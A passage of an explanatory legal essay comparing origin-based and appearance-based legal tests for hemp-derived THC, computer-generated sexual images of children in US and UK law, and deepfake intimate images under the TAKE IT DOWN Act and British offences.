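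| Other cannabinoids with effects like THC's, or marketed as having them, that take the total above 0.4 milligrams | Effect or sales claim | Possibly THCV or HHC |

To apply the first provenance clause, a chemist needs only to identify the molecule and check whether cannabis can make it. The history of the batch is irrelevant, so the clause is almost as easy to apply as a list of banned drugs. The second clause depends entirely on that history. Scarinci Hollenbeck, a law firm, notes that it excludes converted cannabinoids even if they are structurally identical to natural ones. With delta-8, the quantity will usually show that it was converted, since no plant contains enough to fill a vape cartridge. Quantity would not show this for a cannabinoid that cannabis produces in abundance.

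Neither clause depends on the compound's effect on people, so a laboratory-made cannabinoid that isn't intoxicating falls outside the definition of hemp just as delta-8 does.

The effect clause applies to cannabinoids that "have similar effects (or are marketed to have similar effects)" to THC. It resembles the Analogue Act's test of "substantially similar" effect, but under the hemp law the Secretary of Health and Human Services decides which compounds qualify, instead of a jury deciding after the sale. Under the Analogue Act, a sales claim counts against the person who makes it, but under the hemp law it seems to affect how the compound is classified, so one company's advertising could bring a cannabinoid under the cap for every other seller.

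This arrangement could give sellers better notice than the Analogue Act does, if the government publishes its decisions. Congress gave the FDA 90 days to publish lists of the cannabinoids that cannabis can produce and of those with effects like THC's. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026) reports that the FDA had not published the lists by August 2026, six months after the deadline. Regulatory Oversight's *Congress Narrows Federal Definition of Hemp* (2025) names THCV and HHC as compounds that the "similar effects" list might bring under the cap. Until the FDA publishes that list, a company selling THCV has to guess whether the cap applies. The first provenance clause has the same problem because it depends on what cannabis can produce.

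A gummy with 5 milligrams of THC contains nearly 13 times the permitted amount. The limit applies to the whole container, meaning the innermost packaging, however many servings are inside. A company could individually wrap gummies that each meet the limit, but a customer would have to open 13 packets to get the THC now in a single gummy.

The cap also affects products that don't intoxicate anyone. "Full-spectrum" CBD oil retains a little of the plant's THC, and a bottle holding many small doses can exceed 0.4 milligrams in total. Jonathan Miller of the U.S. Hemp Roundtable, an industry group, said even some skin lotions would exceed the limit. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to work with Congress to change the definition to protect some of these CBD products.

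### One clause in force, the rest postponed

The new definition was due to take effect on 12 November 2026. In August the Senate added a delay to a temporary funding bill. The House passed the bill by 370 votes to 48 on 1 September and Trump signed it the next day, according to Cannabis Business Times. The delay moved most of the new definition to 11 December, but the ban on cannabinoids that the plant cannot produce still took effect on 12 November. Since then, hemp-derived THCO has been illegal under federal law while hemp-derived delta-8 has remained legal, although both are made in laboratories.

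cannabusiness.law's *News Flash* predicted that the clause now in force would not bother many in the industry. The larger companies' own proposals suggest the same. They have offered to accept a minimum age of 21, a limit on THC per package and a ban on imported cannabis compounds, which is another provenance rule. The Hemp Guardrails Act, which a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced on 17 November, would raise the THC limit to 1 percent but keep the restrictions on synthetic cannabinoids. An origin rule costs little to a company that extracts its THC from American plants, and it removes some of that company's competitors. The real fight is over the amount of THC, which decides whether the product is worth buying.

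That fight was still going on in early December. *THC ban takes effect in days* (Reed, 2026) reports that 14 Republican senators wrote to Trump on 20 November urging him to oppose any further delay. Meanwhile, the White House was pressing Congress to use the year-end funding bill to keep certain hemp products legal (Angell, 2026, *White House Asks Congress To Keep Hemp Products Legal*). On 4 December, *Bipartisan Senators Revise Hemp Bill With New Regulations* (Angell, 2026) reported that two senators had rewritten their bill to replace the ban with regulation, hoping to attach it to the same funding legislation. Unless Congress acts, the remaining clauses take effect on 11 December, with no grace period for stock already in shops.

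According to *Texas hemp businesses hunker down ahead of federal THC ban* (Bernier, 2026), customers in Texas have been stockpiling gummies and drinks. Cornbread Hemp, a Kentucky company with 105 employees, expects $65 million in sales this year, and its owners say the 0.4-milligram limit would put it out of business.

State policies are diverging. Dozens of states had already regulated or banned these products, and some started new bans before the federal one. Several state attorneys general opposed a delay, partly because states had changed their own laws to match the new definition. García (2026), in *Washington Is About to Ban Most Hemp THC*, counts 16 states where hemp THC will stay legal under state law after 11 December, most of which have not legalised marijuana. Minnesota is keeping its rules for low-dose edibles and drinks. The head of its cannabis agency expected these products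 to remain on sale, though in fewer shops, and said in July that the federal government had not told states how it would enforce the law.

Federal enforcement may be light. The Justice Department lacks the resources to prosecute every marijuana offence and has generally not pursued small cases or businesses that follow state law. It may treat hemp products that legally become marijuana the same way. Many cannabis products stayed on the market after the FDA sent earlier warning letters to their sellers, some over the products' availability to children.

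Courts have not yet settled how the new definition affects state bans. The 2018 farm bill prevents states from blocking shipments of hemp across their territory, and litigants have fought over whether federal law also overrides other state restrictions. Fewer products will qualify for this protection under the narrower definition. Delta-8 gummies shipped through a state that bans them will lose the protection on 11 December, if the date holds.

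## US law on computer-made sexual images of children

The 2025 hemp definition treats laboratory-made delta-8 differently from the identical molecule in a cannabis plant. US law on sexual images of children also distinguishes between images that may look identical, but with better reason, because a photograph of abuse has a victim and a computer-generated image may not. Judges increasingly call all such images child sexual abuse material (CSAM), although the federal statutes still use the term "child pornography".

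The distinction comes from a line of Supreme Court cases reviewed in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026). The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, meaning a work that appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. But in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court reversed a man's conviction for having three reels of obscene film at home. It held that a state has no business telling people what to read or watch in their own houses.

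The Supreme Court treats sexual images of real children as a separate exception to free speech, whether or not they are obscene. *New York v. Ferber* (1982) allowed states to punish the sale of such images because making them involves abusing a child, circulating them prolongs the harm, and selling them gives people a reason to make more. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states to punish possession at home as well, because Ohio wanted to destroy the market, not control the owner's mind. These reasons depend on a real child, so the exception is in effect a provenance test based on whether the maker used a child, not which tool the maker used.

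### The 1996 act and *Ashcroft*

Until 1996, federal law covered only images made with real minors. Congress expected computers to produce convincing substitutes, so it added three more definitions of child pornography in the Child Pornography Prevention Act. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual*, the first covered any image that "is, or appears to be" of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. The second covered images altered to make an identifiable minor appear to be doing so. The third covered anything advertised or described in a way that "conveys the impression" that it showed a minor doing so.

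The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, sued over the "appears to be" and "conveys the impression" clauses. According to the O'Connor Institute's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the other plaintiffs were the publisher of a book on nudism, a painter of nudes and a photographer. The plaintiffs did not challenge the clause on altered images.

Writing for the majority in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, Kennedy (2002) held that both clauses were overbroad. The "appears to be" clause did not require an image to be obscene, so it covered works of serious value, including films in which adults play teenagers. Kennedy gave modern films of *Romeo and Juliet* as an example. The government could save the clause only by bringing it within the exception for child pornography. Kennedy rejected that argument because the Court had based the exception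 on the abuse of children in production, not on what the images showed, and an image made without any child records no crime and creates no victim.

The government also argued that computer-made images lead to abuse indirectly. In *Brief for the Petitioners*, Underwood, Schiffer and colleagues wrote that such images could be used to seduce children just as effectively as real photographs. Kennedy answered that the government cannot ban speech fit for adults to keep it from children. He also rejected the claim that the images encourage paedophiles to offend, because the government had shown only a remote connection between the speech and any abuse.

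The government also argued that real and computer-made images belonged to one market, so it had to suppress both. Kennedy found this implausible. If the two were interchangeable, he wrote, computer-made images would drive out the real ones, since few pornographers would risk prison for abusing a child when a computer image would do. American drug traffickers seem to have behaved this way when cheap fentanyl displaced related drugs. But Kennedy's reasoning depends on people making abuse images for money. An abuser who makes them for himself, or to trade with others like him, has no reason to stop just because a legal substitute exists.

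Finally, the government argued that if nobody can tell a computer image from a photograph, a defendant with real abuse images can claim that they are fakes, and the prosecutor may be unable to prove otherwise. Kennedy answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech, and that protected speech does not lose its protection by resembling unprotected speech.

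This answer is principled, but it does not solve the practical problem. Justice Thomas, who agreed with the result, noted that the government could not name a defendant who had been acquitted by claiming that his images were computer-made. He thought that if technology ever made such claims succeed, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of lawful speech.

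Justice Kennedy objected to the "conveys the impression" clause because one dealer's description of a film made the film illegal for everyone who later owned it, even people who had never seen the advertisement. Congress replaced the clause with an offence aimed only at the person making the claim. The Supreme Court upheld that offence in *United States v. Williams* (2008), so anyone who offers computer-made images as photographs of real children commits a crime by offering them.

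### From "appears to be" to "indistinguishable"

The phrase that replaced "appears to be" came from Justice O'Connor. She agreed with the majority that Congress could not ban images of adults who look young, but she would have upheld the ban on computer-made images by reading "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from". Two other justices joined her on this point. Within a year, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2003) had put her phrase into a bill meant to restore the government's ability to prosecute these offences.

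The bill became the PROTECT Act of 2003. The definition in the U.S. Code now covers a digital or computer-generated image that "is, or is indistinguishable from," that of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. An image is indistinguishable if an ordinary person viewing it would conclude that it shows an actual minor. Drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings do not count as indistinguishable.

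This indistinguishability standard is a resemblance test that an image meets only if an ordinary viewer could not tell it from an authentic one. It is much narrower than the "appears to be" wording, which arguably covered a good drawing. Jurors can also apply it by looking at the image, without the experts that an Analogue Act case requires.

A narrower resemblance test alone would not have answered Kennedy's objection, because even a perfect fake has no victim. Congress therefore added an affirmative defence, which the defendant must prove. Defendants avoid conviction if they show that everyone who took part was an adult, or that nobody used an actual minor to make the image.

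The 1996 act already had a defence of this kind, but the Congressional Research Service (2003) notes that people charged only with possession could not use it and that it required every person used in the production to be an adult. Someone who had used no actors therefore could not rely on it. Kennedy had called the defence incomplete for these reasons, and the new version corrected both faults.

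How an image was made therefore became relevant again, as a defence. Under the older clause on real minors, the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a child was involved. Under the indistinguishability clause, it has to prove only that the image looks as if one was. The defendant then has to prove the image's origin, and should be acquitted if he can show that he generated it without a child. If nobody can establish where the image came from, the defendant loses.

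The class ban on fentanyl-related substances also makes the defendant bear the risk of uncertainty. It is harsher than the PROTECT Act because it offers defendants no defence when the substance is harmless.

The defence is more useful to someone who made an image, because they may still have the files to prove how it was made. Someone who downloaded it may have no way of finding out whether the person in it exists, as Kennedy had pointed out about the earlier version. He left open whether the government could put this burden on a speaker at all, and the Supreme Court has not decided the question since.

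A defendant charged over sexual images of children has a reason to claim that he used AI, whereas under a ban on AI-generated fake nudes he would have a reason to deny it. An offender may also try to make a photograph of a real child look computer-generated. Federal appeals courts have generally let jurors conclude from the images alone that the children in them are real. This was safe when convincing fakes were rare, but it becomes less reliable as image generators improve.

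### Obscene images without a child

The PROTECT Act also created an offence, in section 1466A of title 18, that covers a visual depiction "of any kind", including a drawing or cartoon, that shows a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene. The minor need not exist. Because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, Congress could avoid the question of whether a real child was involved, which had defeated the 1996 act.

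The drawback of relying on obscenity law is that prosecutors must prove obscenity to a jury, under community standards that vary from place to place. The offence also depends on the work as a whole, so it does not cover an image with serious artistic value, however closely the image resembles a photograph.

In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a conviction under this section for receiving anime images. Seaton argued that the law could not apply to images of children who do not exist. The court answered that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional. In March 2026, Seaton petitioned the Supreme Court to review the conviction, emphasising that the case concerned a cartoon that showed no real or real-looking person.

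### The Anderegg case

Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, is accused of generating realistic sexual images of children with AI and sending some to a minor. The Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment* (2024) charged him under the obscenity section rather than the indistinguishability standard. The government concedes that the images do not show an actual child, which would have given him a defence under that standard.

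Anderegg faced four counts, for producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and for transferring obscene material to a minor under 16. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Anderegg*, he asked the trial judge, James Peterson, to dismiss the production and possession counts, arguing that he had a right to make and keep obscene material at home. In February 2025 Peterson dismissed only the possession count. The government appealed on 3 March, according to Newser's *Appeal Asks Is Sex Abuse Material of Fake Kids Legal*.

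The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, upheld Peterson's ruling on 25 August 2026. The government had argued that the case differed from *Stanley* because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. Lee, writing for all three judges, replied that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protected only obscenity involving adults. Lee answered that the decision had depended on the films being in a private home, not on their content.

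The remaining question was whether obscene computer-made images of children are closer to ordinary obscenity, which people may keep at home, or to images of real children, which they may not. The government made the same arguments about grooming, encouragement, the market and proof that Kennedy had rejected in *Ashcroft* in 2002. That ruling had left room for evidence of a stronger link between such images and abuse, but Lee found that the government had only repeated its old claims. The judges looked at some of the research and found it inconclusive. One federal study they cited found that 43.9 percent of possession offenders had also engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence, but that does not show that viewing images caused the conduct.

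The ruling protects very little. Anderegg still faces trial on the other three counts, and the appeals court did not consider whether the Constitution allows the production charge. The right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to buy it, import it or receive it through interstate commerce. Under current law, a person may be free to keep an image at home even though he committed a crime by downloading it, and probably also by making it. Prosecutors will usually be able to charge him with either receiving or producing the image.

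The decision also leaves the possession offence in force elsewhere. It does not contradict the Eighth Circuit, which upheld the same clause against a facial challenge in 2019, because Anderegg challenged the clause only as applied to possession in his own home.

Two of the three judges signed a separate opinion asking for guidance from the Supreme Court. In it, Lee wrote that *Ashcroft* now governs images that viewers can hardly tell from photographs, as O'Connor and Thomas had predicted. He also noted, though the government had not, that researchers had found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If demand for generated images increases demand for real ones as training material, generated images are linked to the abuse, and the reasoning that allowed Ohio to punish home possession may apply.

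The same finding complicates the defence that nobody used an actual minor to make an image. If a model trained partly on abuse photographs produces a picture of a child who does not exist, a court would have to decide whether the maker "used" the children in the training data. Disputes over the origin of hemp products raised a similar question, but tracing one output to particular training images is much harder than tracing delta-8 to CBD. If the training data counted, few defendants could therefore prove the defence.

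Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the *Ashcroft* justices could not have imagined AI-generated images on this scale and that the Supreme Court should reconsider their reasoning. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, calls on the Court to clarify the law. The government had 90 days to seek review, unless it obtained an extension, and no petition had surfaced by early December.

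Thomas's suggestion is probably the best route for the government, since it does not require a finding that fake images cause abuse. But prosecutors would need evidence that defendants with real images are going free because juries cannot rule out that the images were made with AI. In Anderegg's case, prosecutors made this argument without such evidence, and they had already admitted that the images were artificial.

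### Altered images of real children

The clause on altered images has remained in force since 1996. It covers images "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaged in sexually explicit conduct. The prosecution must show that the child is recognisable, for example by face, but need not prove who the child is. It is no defence that nobody used a minor to make the image, because the image shows a real child, even if that child was not involved in any abuse.

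Kennedy remarked in *Ashcroft* that such images affect real children and are in that sense closer to those in *Ferber*, but did not rule on them. Federal appeals courts have since upheld the clause for different reasons. The Second Circuit in 2011, the Sixth in 2012 and the Fifth in 2020 held that the First Amendment does not protect these images. The Eighth Circuit held in 2014 that the child pornography exception did not cover them if the body was an adult's, because nobody had sexually abused the child. It still upheld the conviction because the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in protecting the child.

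In the Sixth Circuit's case, the families of two girls sued Dean Boland, a lawyer and expert witness who had altered stock photographs of the girls to show courts how hard it was to tell real images from fakes. The court upheld an award of $150,000 to each girl. Boland had shown the images in court to help a defendant get a fair trial, but the injury to the girls did not depend on his purpose.

Federal prosecutors can charge people who make or distribute altered images of identifiable children, at least in the many places where an appeals court has approved such charges. The Supreme Court has not said whether the First Amendment exception for child pornography covers these images or whether the government must justify the ban each time. The law on possessing such images at home is even less certain. In 2008 New Hampshire's highest court held that the state could not punish a man for possessing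 pictures that combined girls' faces with adult bodies, because he had not distributed them. Federal courts are not bound by that decision and have been less sympathetic to that reasoning.

AI also blurs the boundary between altered and invented images, because a generator can produce an image of a recognisable child without anyone editing a photograph. The statutory word "created" probably covers such images, and the test is whether the child is recognisable, so the software used is irrelevant. An image that happens to look like a child its maker has never seen is a harder case.

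### The British test

In 1994, two years before Congress legislated on computer-made images, Parliament amended Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978 to cover "pseudo-photographs", meaning images "made by computer-graphics or otherwise" that appear to be photographs. The law treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if it conveys the impression that the person shown is a child, or if that is the predominant impression even though some of the person's physical features are those of an adult.

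The British test resembles the one that *Ashcroft* struck down, but also requires the image to look like a photograph. Under the PROTECT Act, an American juror asks whether an ordinary person would conclude that the image shows an actual minor. A British juror can convict even when certain that a computer invented the child, because the image looks like a photograph and the person in it looks like a child. British law will therefore cover the same images even if people learn to assume that realistic pictures are fake.

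The British Act also does not let a defendant escape conviction by proving that no child was involved. Its defences cover matters such as a legitimate reason for having the image. British courts cannot strike down the Act, so nobody has been able to defeat it by arguing that there was no victim, as the Free Speech Coalition did in the United States.

The photographic requirement can still produce strange results. In *Goodland v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), the defendant had taped together parts of two photographs. The High Court held that this was not a pseudo-photograph, because it was obviously two pictures and did not appear to be one photograph. The judges added that a photocopy of it might have been one. Drawings and other images that do not look photographic fall under a separate 2009 offence of possessing pornographic and grossly offensive images of children, which has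 a lower maximum sentence. That offence applies to private possession at home, where *Stanley* would protect an American.

In October 2024 a judge at Bolton Crown Court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison. Nelson had used software with AI features to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images, which he sold. The prosecution did not have to prove which parts of an image came from a photograph and which from the software, because the image's appearance was enough. The sentence does not show how British courts punish images alone, because Nelson had also encouraged other men to rape children, or how they would treat someone whose images depicted no real child. In the United States, Nelson's images would have fallen under the clause on altered images, so the difference between the two countries' tests would hardly have mattered in his case.

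The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, also targeted software. It included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a program "made or adapted" to create child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. The definition depends on the tool's purpose, so a general image generator that someone could misuse would not qualify, but a version modified to create such images would, even if its owner had never produced one with it. The EU's new ban on certain generating systems also targets the tools themselves.

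A test based only on appearance had hindered people trying to prevent abuse. A company that tested whether its model could produce illegal images risked committing the offence by creating them. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let authorised testers, including AI developers and child-protection charities, do this work. The amendment would give testers special permission and leave the definition unchanged, as American law does for research on Schedule I drugs.

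## The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the UK's intimate-image offences

Until 2025, US federal law gave no clear protection to adults whose faces someone had put on naked bodies. Pressure for a law grew after October 2023, when classmates of two high school students used "nudify" tools to turn clothed photos from the students' social media profiles into fake nudes. According to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025), the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed the House by 409 votes to 2 and the Senate by unanimous consent. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

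The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. The criminal ban took effect immediately, and the removal requirement has applied since 19 May 2026.

### The definition of a digital forgery

The Act calls a criminal fake a "digital forgery". The picture or video must be an "intimate visual depiction", a term the Act borrows from a 2022 law that lets victims sue. The term includes images of exposed genitals, a woman's bare nipples and sexually explicit conduct. An image that software has altered to show a clothed woman in a bikini does not normally qualify, even if she finds it degrading.

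The image must also show an "identifiable individual", meaning someone whose face, likeness or other distinguishing feature appears with it. A unique birthmark is enough, so the Act can still cover a picture with the head cropped out.

The definition also has a provenance element, which requires that someone made the image with software, machine learning, AI or "any other computer-generated or technological means", including by altering an authentic picture. Both an image generator and an ordinary editing program qualify. Because the list begins with "software", a court could not easily confine it to deep learning, as it might confine Delaware's definition. The element excludes almost nothing that could pass for a photograph. A staged picture of a lookalike might fall outside it, but even a camera is arguably a technological means.

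The resemblance element largely determines which images are covered. "When viewed as a whole by a reasonable person", the image must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". The TAKE IT DOWN Act takes the word "indistinguishable" from the 2003 law on computer-made sexual images of children but omits that law's definition of it.

That omission may help prosecutors if people stop trusting photographs. A viewer who distrusts every photograph still cannot tell a good fake from a real one, so the fake remains a forgery under the plain meaning of "indistinguishable".

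### What else the prosecution must prove

If the victim is an adult, the defendant must have knowingly used an online service to publish the forgery without the victim's consent. Agreeing to the making of an image does not count as agreeing to its publication. The publication must also cause harm or be intended to, and the harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. Intent to harm is not required if harm results, so a man who posts a fake nude of an actress out of admiration commits a crime if it harms her.

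What the image depicts must not be "a matter of public concern", a phrase from First Amendment law. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that this includes anything of legitimate news interest, even if the speech is inappropriate or controversial. A realistic fake nude used as political satire might therefore be lawful. The subject's fame alone probably does not make an image lawful, because the Act would then give politicians no protection.

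The victim must also not have voluntarily exposed what is depicted "in a public or commercial setting". Congress used the same words for authentic photographs, where they make sense, but they fit forgeries badly because what a forgery depicts never happened. They may also exclude the other person in a face swap. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) notes, linking to an earlier article, that every deepfake involves at least two people. The body often belongs to an adult performer, who might be recognisable by a tattoo but exposed their body commercially.

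Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, if the victim is under 18, the prosecutor does not have to prove lack of consent or actual harm, but the defendant must have intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. The Act leaves out images that already count as child pornography or as obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, for which other laws set longer sentences. Publishing a forgery carries up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if a minor. Threatening to publish one in order to extort or distress someone carries up to 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if a minor.

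Other exceptions cover police and intelligence work, evidence in legal proceedings, medical and scientific uses, and people who report an image or seek help after receiving one. People may also publish intimate images of themselves, including fake ones.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not define "knowingly" or "publish". In ordinary English, to publish is to make something public, so a court might decide that sending a fake to one person in a direct message is not a crime under the Act. The Congressional Research Service found one federal court that had treated direct messages on Twitter as publishing, though under a different section of the same statute.

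The Act's "knowingly" requirement may make it harder to convict people who pass on a fake. A man who reposts a forgery because he thinks it is a genuine leaked photograph can argue that he did not know it was forged, and the more realistic the fake, the more believable his argument. The Act has a separate offence for authentic images, but it may not apply because the picture he posted is a fake.

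### The first prosecutions

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* describes how he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025 with threats of violence and nude images, some real and some AI-generated. He sent one woman's co-workers a video that appeared to show her having sex with her father. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse.

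In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act accounts for little of that. The Act carries a maximum of two years when the victim is an adult, and could apply only to what he published in the last weeks of his campaign, after Trump signed it.

The next two cases rely on the Act alone. According to the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, Cornelius Shannon of New Jersey posted at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, and Arturo Hernandez of Texas posted about 113 albums showing about 50. Agents arrested both men in May 2026. Their alleged victims included actresses, singers and politicians, and Hernandez's also included women who were not public figures. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* reports that one of Hernandez's albums allegedly started from graduation pictures in a school yearbook.

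In June 2026 the US government seized two websites, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, that hosted hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of famous women. This was the first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Italian police had alerted American authorities to the sites, and French police arrested a man in Nice.

All of these cases involve many images or persistent harassment. Beck doubts the Act will help as much in the more common case of a man who makes a few fakes of a former girlfriend or a colleague. Federal prosecutors take few cases of that size, and the two-year maximum sentence gives them little reason to take more. Local police are better placed to act, but Ohio, where Strahler lived, had no law specifically about deepfakes.

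### Fakes that look fake

One of Strahler's victims could tell that the videos of her were not real because they looked glossy and mismatched and the body was not like hers. Her evidence does not settle whether they were "indistinguishable", since the reasonable person in the definition does not know what her body looks like, and her co-workers may not have known either. Strahler pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide the question.

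Some of Hernandez's albums allegedly begin with an ordinary picture of a woman that morphs into a picture of her undressed. A defendant who goes to trial could argue that anyone who watches the change knows the nude is fake, and that the Act requires the image to be "viewed as a whole". The prosecution could answer that the final frames are a depiction in their own right, and that people can copy them without the beginning. The Act does not specify how much of a file counts as the whole.

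The seized websites raise the same problem because they had the word "fake" in their names. A federal judge still found probable cause to believe that they were violating the Act, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. This is only weak support for ignoring labels, because probable cause is a far lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt and judges normally issue seizure warrants without hearing from the other side.

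Visibly fake images may be common. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025), a workshop paper on the tools people use to make fake nudes of adults, describes nearly 200 "nudifying" programs, many built on older open-source face-swapping models. One of the best known of these models was trained on a set of face images 1/28,000 the size of the training set for Stable Diffusion, a leading image generator, so viewers can often tell that its output is fake. Many tools also stamp "FAKE" or "AI-generated" on the picture, or the person posting it adds a caption saying that it is not really the woman named.

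Ding and Suresh did not measure how often this happens, and much of their evidence dates from 2019 to 2023. Better image generators have since become widely available, so flaws are probably rarer now. Labels, by contrast, are free and take a second to add. If courts decide that a label takes an image outside the definition, people who make these images will have a reason to add one, much as drug sellers printed "not for human consumption" on their packets.

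The paper argues that a deepfake still does much of the harm when viewers can tell it is fake. The woman depicted can suffer mental distress, damage to her reputation, financial costs and further abuse, and other women may withdraw from the internet for fear of the same treatment. One maker of deepfakes argued that a victim can simply say the image is not her. Ding and Suresh reply with a survey in which people thought pornographic deepfakes were no less wrong when they were labelled as fictional.

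A clear label removes most of the harm from a forged video of a politician's speech or a cloned voice asking for money, because these fakes do harm by deceiving people. Sexual images also humiliate the person shown, and onlookers can take part in that humiliation even when they know the image is fake. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's indistinguishability standard therefore suits election deepfakes and fraud better than the sexual images Congress applied it to.

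Congress may still have had a reason to include the indistinguishability requirement, which keeps obvious parody outside the criminal law and so helps the government against an overbreadth challenge. But the Act already protects much parody through its exception for matters of public concern, and it requires proof of harm or an intention to cause it. For images of adults, Congress could probably have relied on those elements instead.

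### The British wording

Since January 2024, the Sexual Offences Act 2003 has made it a crime in England and Wales to share, without consent, a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state. The definition of a photograph includes an image made or altered "by computer graphics or in any other way" that appears to be a photograph, so prosecutors do not have to prove how the image was made.

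The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it a crime, from 6 February 2026, to create such an image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create it. The offences apply to a "purported intimate image", which must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person, and must appear to show them as an adult in an intimate state.

The British offences cover images that appear to be photographs, whether or not anyone would be deceived. This closes the gap for flawed and labelled fakes, such as a nude with a malformed hand or one with "FAKE" stamped across a corner. Stylised images are still not covered because they do not appear to be photographs. If a man has a generator draw his colleague naked as an anime character, the image falls outside both the British offences and the American one, even if everyone in the office recognises her.

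It is less certain that the offences cover very crude composites, like the two taped-together photographs in *Goodland*. The newer offences cover an image that appears to "include" a photograph of the person, which should make Goodland's defence harder to run, but the prosecution would still have to show that the person appears to be in an intimate state.

The British wording avoids several other gaps in the American law. Sharing includes showing or giving an image to one other person, so a single direct message is enough. An "intimate state" includes being covered only by underwear. The basic sharing offence requires no particular motive and no proof of harm, though sharing to cause distress or for sexual gratification raises the maximum sentence to two years. Because one offence covers both images that show a person and images that only appear to, the prosecution does not have to prove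 whether a picture is real.

That last difference could matter in a case like Strahler's. He sent the same woman pictures she had never seen, of herself changing clothes and using the bathroom. A woman who may have been secretly filmed cannot always tell whether an image is genuine. American prosecutors have to charge someone with publishing an authentic image or with publishing a forgery, or charge both and let the jury choose.

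The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies only to publishing an image or threatening to publish it, so it has no equivalent to the UK offences of creating and requesting one. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on his phone commits no offence under the Act, but he does in England, as does a man who pays an anonymous stranger to make one. Ding and Suresh counted more than 1,700 paid services of this kind. The British law lets police act before an image spreads, but only if they find out about it, and people who make images in private rarely tell anyone. The EU has gone further by banning certain systems that generate these images.

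British law is broader than American law, but it places some burden on lawful expression. A person who had a good reason to share or create an image, such as a journalist exposing the trade, has to prove a reasonable excuse, whereas an American prosecutor must prove that what the image shows is not a matter of public concern. Parliament could accept this more easily than Congress because its laws do not face overbreadth challenges.

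### The removal duty

The duty to remove images applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what their users post. It also applies to services that publish non-consensual intimate images as part of their business. Email and broadband providers are exempt, as are sites that mostly publish material they select themselves.

A person who appears in an image, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed written request. It must identify the image well enough for the platform to find it, state a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual, and give contact details. The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. In that time it must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies".

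The Act does not clearly apply the removal duty to fakes. The criminal part distinguishes between an "intimate visual depiction" and a "digital forgery", but the removal part mentions only intimate visual depictions. A court might conclude that Congress chose different words to mean different things, in which case platforms would not have to remove forgeries. But the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, and the Congressional Research Service thinks a court could rely on that to include forgeries.

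The second reading is more natural for a law whose full title mentions "Technological Deepfakes". It might make the removal duty broader than the crime. If an intimate visual depiction can be computer-made, nothing in the removal part requires it to be indistinguishable from a real one, so a platform might have to remove a visibly fake nude that nobody could be prosecuted for posting.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the duty, has taken the broad view. Its guide for businesses lists "digital forgeries" among the images covered and describes them as digitally created or altered, without mentioning the indistinguishability standard. On its business blog, the agency wrote that people can have these images taken down whether they are "real or fake" (FTC, 2026). Courts may disagree, but a platform that wants to avoid trouble will probably follow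 the agency.

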